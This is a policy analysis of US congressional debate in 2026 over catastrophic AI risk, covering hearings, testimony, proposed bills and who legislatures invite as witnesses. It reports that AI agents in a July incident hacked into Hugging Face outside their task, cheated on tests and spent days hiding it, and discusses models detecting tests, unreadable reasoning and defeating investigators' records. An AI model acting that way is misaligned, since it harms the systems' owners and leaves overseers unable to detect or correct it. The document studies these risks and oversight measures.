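Some members were anxious even before that. On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, each member raised a different worry. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to use somebody's likeness in AI pornography. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the act immoral.

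Members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it appeared able to break into banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he did not think AI would kill them. He still wanted serious federal funding for safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, who had warned another House committee in 2025 about losing control of superintelligence, spoke this time about the country losing its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, said voters expect their representatives, not companies, to protect them.

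The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost of Florida, hoped that AI would cure diseases but did not trust Congress to write sensible rules in time. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised a panellist's automated factories and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. The roundtable touched on at least four frames. The experts did not ask for any single law.

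### The warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He also gave up his shares in the company. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought this could happen in the next few years.

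These posts are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. A few sentences cannot explain how a present-day model would lead to human extinction, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to join a company known for its concern about safety. But Coxon chose to give up his shares, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting his employer's product.

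Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Altman had told senators in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Supporting a voluntary slowdown doesn't contradict that, but his public emphasis had changed a great deal in 16 months.

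Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who had run the closed forums of 2023, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and the danger of AI cyberattacks on infrastructure. His request combined the competition and catastrophic-risk frames.

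Republican leaders resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean that "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that Congress meet the heads of AI companies. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House also had little time to act, with only four working days left before members went home to campaign for the 3 November elections.

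### The private briefing and the White House meeting

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026) broke the news on 9 September in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. Sanders scheduled the hour-long briefing for 16 September on Capitol Hill, with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate; Max Tegmark, who had raised the gap in the EU's AI Act in 2022; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

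On 19 September, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* on Tegmark's view of Washington after the bipartisan Senate briefing. It is unclear which senators attended, and there is no official transcript of the speakers' remarks.

Tegmark thought that concern about AI was finally gaining attention. He wanted an "FDA for AI", an agency like the one that approves medicines. Gary Marcus had also asked for one in 2023. Tegmark's view of the campaign's success is weak evidence because he was one of the campaigners, though Sanders did produce a bill a week later. Sanders had announced his plan for the bill before the briefing, so the idea did not come from the speakers there.

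Johnson's preferred meeting took place on 29 September, when he and Trump met privately with AI executives at the White House. The executives signed a commitment to safety values, including controls and audits that companies should put in place. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Courts cannot enforce a moral commitment, but the administration could point to it as an alternative when people asked for a law.

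### Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had led the 2023 Senate hearings with Richard Blumenthal, now chaired a subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September. In his letter to Altman, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. CyberScoop reported that he promised to examine the Hugging Face breach and what he called growing allegations of existential risk. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

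Hawley also invited Altman to testify on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those meetings were also private briefings, and they gave senators and the public no sworn answers from the company whose models had caused the incident.

The hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists as witnesses Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company. The fifth witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures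 Project.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He gave the subcommittee the fullest argument for catastrophic risk, and published his statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). It has five steps:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence, and they plan to get there by automating AI research. AI already writes almost all their code. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would do the whole research process by the end of 2028.
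2. Once that happens, people will know much less about the work. Human researchers today resemble managers of AI employees. Later they would resemble the board of a company that employs only AIs, and would depend on AI explanations of what was going on.
3. AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it.
4. Researchers are becoming less able to notice this.
5. Companies would therefore put systems with possible hidden goals in charge of designing their successors, which would go on to transform the economy and enter the military.

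For the third step, Kokotajlo relied on the July incident. He said the models knew their actions were outside the assigned task but went ahead. They had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, so the tests had not predicted their behavior. He said the young science of alignment was more like psychology than engineering, and feared that companies would mistake a patch for a solution.

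The fourth step is the most important, because hidden goals are much less dangerous if people can find them. Kokotajlo gave three reasons for expecting detection to get worse. Models increasingly understand when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to read much of a model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he thinks this is ending. Models are also becoming better than people at hacking, which would help them alter the records that investigators use.

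The July incident is evidence both for and against this step. Investigators recovered enough of the agents' messages to work out much of what had happened, so the agents had failed to hide it. But Stan reported that outside researchers were still finding traces on other websites in September. A more capable system might hide more, though better tools might also help people detect more. Kokotajlo gave reasons to think that detection was falling behind at the time, but he did not show that this was inevitable.

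The first step depends on a forecast. Hobbhahn told senators that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. A different date would change the problem's urgency but not remove it. The second step is easier to check. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations.

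### More transparency and less computing for AI research

Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties, reveal how much computing they devote to alignment and control, and share information that helps outsiders measure and predict progress.

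His second request was that companies move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. He argued that cutting that share to, for example, 10 per cent would slow the race towards automated research and free chips for safety work, useful products and lower prices. He wanted the US government to intervene because Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so. He proposed judging any promise to slow down by whether the trend lines of progress at the two companies bend downwards.

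Such a legal limit would need a definition of AI research. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company could label it either way. To check the label, a regulator would need detailed access to the company's computers, so the second request depends partly on the first. The limit would still be easier to enforce than a rule against unsafe intentions, because a regulator can count chips and the hours they run.

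The limit also goes much further than Altman's 2023 proposal. A licence would have let an agency examine a powerful model before release, but Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with how companies use models internally. A developer could comply fully with release rules and still automate its research with a system that nobody outside the company had tested.

### What the other witnesses wanted

Painter told senators that the Hugging Face break-in was a by-product of a more ambitious plan, in which the agents cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He asked for more public disclosure of what advanced models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also pointed out that policymakers cannot know how common such incidents are if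 companies leave many of them unreported (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Hobbhahn asked Congress to require **embedded evaluations**, in which independent researchers get the same access as a company's employees and test a model throughout its development. Testers who see only the finished model may be observing it when it can detect that it is being tested. Embedded researchers can also examine how the model behaved during training and when used inside the company. Hobbhahn also wanted monitoring and controls to prevent incidents, and reasoning records that people can read.

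The last request may be hard to meet. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form humans could no longer interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly outside English in ways they could not fully understand. He thought training another model to translate was a "very brittle solution". Congress could require companies to keep reasoning readable, which might reduce performance, but it could not order anyone to decode reasoning that has already become unreadable.

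Ohm concentrated on who pays. Victims can already sue under state negligence and product liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended that Congress:

- let people sue AI developers and deployers for damages under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law;
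- impose **strict liability**, under which a company pays even if it was careful, when an AI cyberattack causes serious injury or death;
- pass a comprehensive federal privacy law.

He also told Liu that strict liability should cover damage to critical infrastructure. Courts may have to decide some of these questions first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

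Gaudette had the least to say about catastrophe. He thought AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial equipment, not necessarily inventing new ones. An AI system helped someone attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, by rapidly trying thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette wanted Congress to modernize the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and give utilities a clear federal contact during an attack. He said many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks.

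His evidence supports the present-harms frame better than the catastrophic-risk frame, and his remedies would be useful whether or not AI ever escapes human control. But Kokotajlo's proposal on computing power makes sense only if the danger of losing control is real and close.

### Hawley's remedy

Although Hawley had cited a 10 per cent chance of extinction in his letter, he said at the hearing that he was unsure AI would cause it. He was more concerned about cyberattacks. He described AI agents as a product, and argued that a company that recklessly makes one should pay if the agent shuts down a hospital emergency room or a bank. This is a version of the right to sue he had wanted in 2023.

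The warnings of extinction therefore helped to start an inquiry whose chair had favoured a particular remedy for years. The new evidence still mattered, because the case for that remedy had rested on hypothetical injuries and now a company had been hacked. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

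Ohm's proposal is tougher on companies in the worst cases. To show recklessness, a victim usually has to prove that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Strict liability removes this burden. Neither approach would do much about extinction, because no court would be left to award damages. A large enough threat of liability might still make developers more careful beforehand, if they expect that they could be made to pay for the damage.

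Hawley also refused to give AI companies an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. He suspected them of wanting to write their own regulations. This is a problem for the voluntary slowdown that Amodei and Altman supported, because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly might be illegal collusion. If Congress will not let them agree, the slowdown has to come from a government rule or from each company acting alone.

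### China at the catastrophe hearing

Some members still framed AI as a competition with China. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but did not expect China to pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also felt torn between the dangers of AI and the disadvantages of slowing down alone.

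Gallego questioned their assumption, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had called for systems to monitor AI's risks. But Beijing's control of what chatbots write does not show that it would slow the development of more capable models. Gallego's point is stronger against the claim that China would accept any risk than against the claim that it would use an American pause to catch up.

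Kokotajlo gives another answer in his written recommendations, saying that slowing American companies would also slow advances in China. This depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and on whether they have enough chips and ideas to continue on their own. The hearing did not settle how much they depend on American progress.

### The sceptics

Several House Republicans distrusted the companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist and technology entrepreneur, said there was "a false sense of urgency". He said the executives predicting doom could stop the work in their own companies, so he thought they must have another motive. Brad Knott of North Carolina feared that big firms wanted the government to suppress their smaller competitors. Prior (2026) collected these views in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday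 Warnings*.

Witnesses in Washington and London had already raised Knott's worry about regulatory capture in 2023. It is a good reason to examine the details of any rule that companies propose, but not to dismiss Coxon, who had left the industry, or Kokotajlo, whose second request would hurt the biggest developers most.

Downing's argument also overlooks competition. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues, so its chief executive can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But Downing had noticed a real gap between what the executives said and what they did, and Kokotajlo complained about it too. Hawley distrusted the companies as much as Downing or Knott did, and concluded that Congress should make them liable.

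Other Republicans doubted Congress's ability to deal with AI. Ralph Norman of South Carolina called AI "too complex a subject" when a reporter asked about acting before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida said that AI would cure cancer and needs a kill switch, but that Congress lacks the expertise to tell a new industry what to do. He suggested repealing Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Repeal would do little about an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer, because that damage doesn't come from a user's post.

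Scepticism came from Democrats as well as Republicans. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." People who bring extreme predictions to this member usually undermine their own credibility. That reaction is to how warnings sound and doesn't address whether they are right, but it does suggest a risk in opening a briefing with extinction, since a legislator who stops listening will not hear the narrower requests that follow. The same Democrat still wanted a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other committees' staff from learning the subject.

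Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the June draft on preemption, disagreed with his more relaxed colleagues. He said that recent "warning shots" were very concerning and hoped Congress would act before AI had its own Chernobyl. He took Trump's comments as an attack on excessive regulation, not on all oversight. But Trump had also called the idea that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

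### Bills introduced, none enacted

Members responded with many proposals, some of which began before September. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing programme | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Introduced in September 2025 |
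| Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Ensure that people can halt the most powerful AI systems | Introduced |
| Independent security audits | Six House members from both parties | Require developers of the most powerful models to use auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Standards for AI agents | Mike Lawler, Josh Gottheimer | Have NIST, the standards agency, help organisations identify, monitor and cut off agents on their networks | Announced in September 2026 |
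| Tests and reports on catastrophic risks | Senators from both parties | Require companies to test for such dangers and report them | No published text by 15 September 2026 |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban it permanently and create a Department of AI | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents | Announced in late September 2026 |

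Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Federal authorities could also order a halt, according to an article on the website of Lieu's office. Moran's support shows that the idea can appeal to people who mainly see AI as an opportunity. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish", and the rule would leave ordinary business alone except in an emergency.

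An off switch works only if somebody knows when to use it. If Kokotajlo is right that people are losing the ability to notice misbehaviour, a company might leave a dangerous system running because it looks fine. A model also becomes much harder to shut down once copies exist on computers that its developer does not control. Lieu answered doubts about feasibility by saying that if people cannot turn off rogue AI, they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". His answer is a reason to find out early whether the switch works, which would require the kind of testing other bills propose.

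Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest. The bill they unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In July, Casar had asked for mandatory independent tests, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

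Sanders' bill would permanently ban AI "superintelligence", and the new department would have Cabinet rank, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Sanders had earlier said the legislation would also pause advanced AI. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

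The nuclear comparison fits the size of the feared harm better than the practical problem. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. Prosecutors would need one that works before a superintelligent system exists, because a ban that applies only afterwards would come too late. European lawmakers facing a similar problem used computing power as a substitute, and the AI Act still has the weaknesses of that approach.

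The more moderate bipartisan Senate plan to require tests and reports on catastrophic risks had seemed close. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. In 2024 the forum leaders had left its main requirement, mandatory safety testing, for further study.

### The select committee and the next Congress

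Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Responsibility for AI is spread across committees on commerce, security, justice, energy and other subjects, which rarely act together. A select committee could gather evidence in one place and keep expert staff. Its usefulness would depend on its powers, because many select committees can investigate and recommend but cannot send a bill to the floor. Some members objected that the new committee would intrude on their own committees' work.

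Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance if Democrats won the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had promised to make AI a priority but had not decided about the committee. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for a joint committee with members from both chambers. It wants the committee because of the danger of automated AI research, which was also the focus of Kokotajlo's testimony.

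Many Democrats had talked since September about acting in 2027, and their gains in the November elections improved their chances of doing so. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Committee members and chairs can also change, which affects who calls the next witnesses.

Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes, and even a Democratic majority would need many Republican votes to override him. The kill switch, audit and liability proposals have supporters in both parties. The proposed ban on superintelligence began with two progressives, and the president has dismissed the danger it is meant to prevent.

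## Who gets invited

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its committee chairs will decide which experts members hear from on AI. Political scientists have studied how earlier chairs chose witnesses on every subject Congress handles, and their findings give a baseline for judging whether the people who have briefed legislatures on AI are an unusual group.

### Six decades of congressional witnesses

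In their study of congressional hearings, Ban and colleagues recorded 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They knew the affiliation of about 97 per cent and sorted these witnesses into 18 types. They chose affiliation because a committee knows it before sending an invitation, and because nobody can reliably measure the political views of so many people.

| Group | Types, with their share of all witnesses |
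|---|---|
| Government | Federal agencies 25.0%, state and local government 10.6%, Congress itself 9.8%, schools 1.1% |
| Research and non-profit | Membership associations 9.4%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, other non-profits 7.5% |
| Business | Companies 8.9%, trade associations 6.5%, agriculture 1.6% |
| Labour | Unions 2.3% |
| Other | Private citizens 2.8%, health care 1.7%, lawyers and lobbyists 1.3%, Native American groups 1.2%, courts 0.9%, religious groups 0.6%, international bodies 0.4% |

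Committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, when the House alone heard 29,665 in two years, so each invitation matters more.

In House hearings on legislation, the mix of witnesses depends partly on whether the committee already has a bill. A committee without one gives more of its places to federal officials, researchers and companies. Once it has a bill, it invites more people from a wider range of organisations, and unions, trade associations and membership groups get a larger share. Ban and colleagues think committees want to learn how a problem works before they have a bill, and who will support the bill once they have one. Most of the big AI hearings came before any bill, so companies and professors would probably have been prominent even if the AI industry had no special influence.

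When the president and the House majority belong to different parties, federal officials' share of those invited falls by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from universities and think tanks rises by two points, from an average of about 9 per cent. Officials know a great deal about how a policy works, but they also speak for the president. The difference in invitations is largest on subjects that the president emphasises in State of the Union speeches.

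Congress's own expertise also affects whom it invites. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised committees on new technology and helped them weigh competing scientific opinions until Republican leaders closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most with the others, before and after the closure. The two committees' invitations to researchers fell by at least 24 per cent, rather than rising to fill the gap. The estimate rests on only two committees, and the same leaders also cut committee staff that year. Still, it suggests that a committee needs some expertise of its own to find experts. Congress had not reopened the office when the AI hearings began in 2023.

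Ban and colleagues also measured how much of each witness's vocabulary came from a list of words associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. The method doesn't distinguish good analysis from bad, because a baseless forecast in technical language would score as well as a careful measurement.

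Witnesses do not fully control what they talk about, because members' questions take up much of a hearing. For *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings with 69,149 witnesses, covering about 20 years up to April 2022. They removed the speakers' names and trained a language model to guess the questioner's party from the question alone. The model was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for always guessing the more common party.

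The model reached 63 per cent in the two chambers' Judiciary committees, against a baseline of 55, but did no better than the baseline in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz later held his hearing on winning the AI race. Rudra and colleagues suspect that the parties' questions differ most where both sides share a broad goal but frame it differently. The data are from before the hearings on ChatGPT, so they don't show how partisan questions about AI are. But members can use questions to raise a subject that the panel would have left out, as Edward Markey did with biased mortgage software in May 2025.

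### Counting the AI witnesses

Leach gives two different totals for the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. In her methods section she writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix names 21. But when she argues that industry was central to the testimony, she writes that its representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, and refers readers to the same appendix. The total of 21 is the better one to use because anyone can check the names. Her labels divide them as follows:

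- eight from the technology industry;
- three who combined industry with research (Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell);
- two former industry employees (Helen Toner and William Saunders);
- four academics with no industry label;
- three from the media business;
- one state official.

The technology industry's share is 38 per cent if only the first group counts, and 62 per cent if everyone with a current or former tie to the industry does. Leach's description of the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry depends on the higher figure, which includes Saunders, who told senators that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was building.

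Comparing speakers across legislatures means sorting them all by one rule, and the simplest is their employer on the day they spoke. This puts Marcus, Bengio and Toner with the universities. Mitchell, who worked for the AI company Hugging Face, and the three media representatives count as business.

*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) names the guests at the last eight of the Senate's nine private AI Insight Forums, who filled 143 places. *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives a total of 165 for all nine. Minutes of the European Parliament's special committee on AI (European Parliament, 2021) list six experts on a panel about cybersecurity and defence. Another four spoke on the committee's first panel about bias later that year.

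| Series | Speakers | Business | Universities, think tanks and non-profits | Unions | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committees, all subjects, 1960–2018 | 732,021 | 17% | 25% | 2% | 46% | 9% |
| Senate "Oversight of AI", 2023–24 | 21 | 12 (57%) | 7 (33%) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Senate Insight Forums 2–9, 2023 | 143 | 54 (38%) | 63 (44%) | 13 (9%) | 6 (4%) | 7 (5%) |
| House of Lords inquiry, 2023 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 13 (32%) | 0 | 9 (22%) | 0 |
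| European Parliament special committee, two panels, 2021 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) | 0 | 4 (40%) | 0 |
| Lectures to China's legislature, 2018 and 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (100%) | 0 |

Business had a much larger share of speakers in the British and American AI series than in Congress's general record. This is partly because federal officials, who usually fill a quarter of the seats, were almost absent from the Senate's AI sessions. Excluding government speakers, business's share is 32 per cent in the general record, 39 per cent at the forums, 59 per cent in the Lords inquiry and 60 per cent in the Senate hearings. The closed forums that critics attacked for favouring industry were therefore closer to the general record than the public hearings were.

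The critics were mostly attacking the first forum, which the table omits. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reports a guest list of 22 names, 13 of them chief executives of technology companies. Adding this forum brings the business share of all nine to at least 41 per cent. It also included labour, civil society and academic experts, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, although Lazzaro writes that it consisted only of powerful technology executives. The guests became more varied later. By the end, "there were a lot of folks who do real work", Mike Capps, the head of the AI company Howso, told Lazzaro.

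The European figures are the weakest in the table because they cover only ten speakers from a series of 30 hearings. Other sessions did include companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) mentions business representatives among the speakers, and the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI, Agriculture and Food Security’* describes panels from government, industry, academia and civil society.

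China's two lecturers, Tan Tieniu and Sun Ninghui, were senior scientists at a state academy, though Sun's institute had ties to some of the chip makers he discussed.

A single session can be far more lopsided than a series. All four witnesses at Cruz's hearing in May 2025 were company executives, while only one of the five at Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue AI in September 2026 worked for a company. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee balanced its inquiry across weeks. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the opening session included the head of the government's AI taskforce, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor and Stability AI. A week later the committee heard IBM, BT, a start-up founder and a venture investor, all from business. In October it heard two professors and the head of Digital Catapult, an innovation centre.

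A witness's employer is also only a rough guide to what they will say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Christina Montgomery of IBM both count as business witnesses, but Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and Montgomery wanted no rules for the technology itself. The shares in the table therefore measure access, and finding out which frames legislators heard still requires reading the testimony.

### Who is missing

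No union representative spoke at the six Senate hearings or gave oral evidence to the Lords inquiry. Unions had 13 of the 143 places at the later forums, including five at the session on jobs, where they made up a third of the guests. Most union representatives are officials, not the workers whose jobs are changing, though Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United is a nurse. After the second forum, the writer and director Justine Bateman complained that only one of the 43 guests at the first two forums, the president of the Writers Guild of America, was an artist.

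People whom AI has harmed are even rarer among those invited. Private citizens who represent no organisation make up less than 3 per cent of congressional witnesses on all subjects, and nobody on the AI lists appears simply as someone AI has harmed. Lawyers and campaigners usually speak for them. At the forum on elections, the civil rights lawyer Damon Hewitt described two activists who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to discourage voting by mail. Melanie Campbell, whose organisation had sued the activists and won, was also a guest. But the calls used primitive technology, and Hewitt cited them to warn that AI could make such abuses worse.

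Committees have some reason to prefer experts. An injured person can describe what happened but often cannot tell which company's model caused it or whether the case is typical. But someone who has tried to contest an automated decision knows where the complaint stalled, which is useful evidence for a legislature deciding whether existing remedies work.

The foreign experts who appear come mainly from friendly countries. The Senate heard Bengio, from Montreal, and the European Parliament heard a member of the US Congress. None of the guests Miller lists worked for a Chinese institution, even though competition with China came up at each of the last two forums. Two China specialists from Georgetown University attended instead, so senators learned about China's plans from people who had no part in making them. There are practical obstacles to inviting Chinese scientists, who may not be free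 to criticise their government in public.

Civil society was better represented at the forums and in Brussels than at the Senate hearings. Leach's appendix mentions it only as the former field of one witness, David Evan Harris. Think tanks and non-profits held 44 places at the forums, but they ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the free-market Cato Institute, so they cannot all be counted as supporters of regulation.

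Invited experts may also get little time to speak. The forum on high-impact uses gave 16 guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if shared equally. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and race, wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but never got another turn. The programme for the European Parliament's March 2026 hearing, *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era*, set aside 15 of its 90 minutes for the invited experts' presentations.

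### Should companies testify?

The best reason to invite company staff is that they have information outsiders lack. Before a model's release, hardly anyone outside the company knows what it can do. Only the developer can say how much computing power it uses for safety or how often its agents break their instructions. Staff can also tell legislators whether a proposed rule is workable. Brad Smith's figures on how long different permits delay a data centre were among the most useful at Cruz's hearing, and a professor might not have had them.

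The best reason to be wary of inviting companies is that they choose which facts to present. Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, reportedly told the forum on high-impact uses that his software had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers and helped investigators find child abusers. A union leader answered that such tools have also helped monitor workers and unmask protesters. Both sets of examples matter to a facial recognition law, but senators heard the second only because a critic was also invited. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time.

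Guests' interests may affect their judgements as well as the facts they present. At the forum on catastrophic risk, each guest had to give a probability of doom from artificial general intelligence. Stuart Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Without a transcript, nobody can check this. Their belief could also have come first, since people who think AI is safe are more willing to work for AI companies or invest in them.

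A committee can learn what companies know without hearing from executives by demanding documents, questioning former employees or hearing independent testers. Former staff can speak more freely, although their knowledge goes out of date, and testers know only what companies let them see. Congress can also compel a witness to appear. If legislators need the facts, they have a stronger case for requiring companies to disclose them than for giving executives most of the witness seats.

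Committees can also widen the pool by inviting written evidence from anybody, as the Lords committee did from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. But organisations with policy staff find it easiest to write a submission, and a worker may never hear about the inquiry. Members also can't question a document, and nearly half of the people the peers chose to question came from business.

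Companies also have access to legislators outside hearings. In 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or their trade groups. Balancing the witness panels would not remove this advantage, which could be a reason to reserve more of the public seats for people who cannot afford a lobbyist.

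### Two guest lists on one day

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer and his three co-hosts held the last two Insight Forums. Both dealt with powerful AI and its dangers, but the guests were entirely different.

| | Eighth forum, on risk | Ninth forum, on national security |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | 17, including Bengio, Russell, Malo Bourgon, Andrew Ng and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic | 21, including the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt |
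| Schumer's opening | Asked for each guest's probability of doom and of hope | Referred to China eight times in about 450 words |
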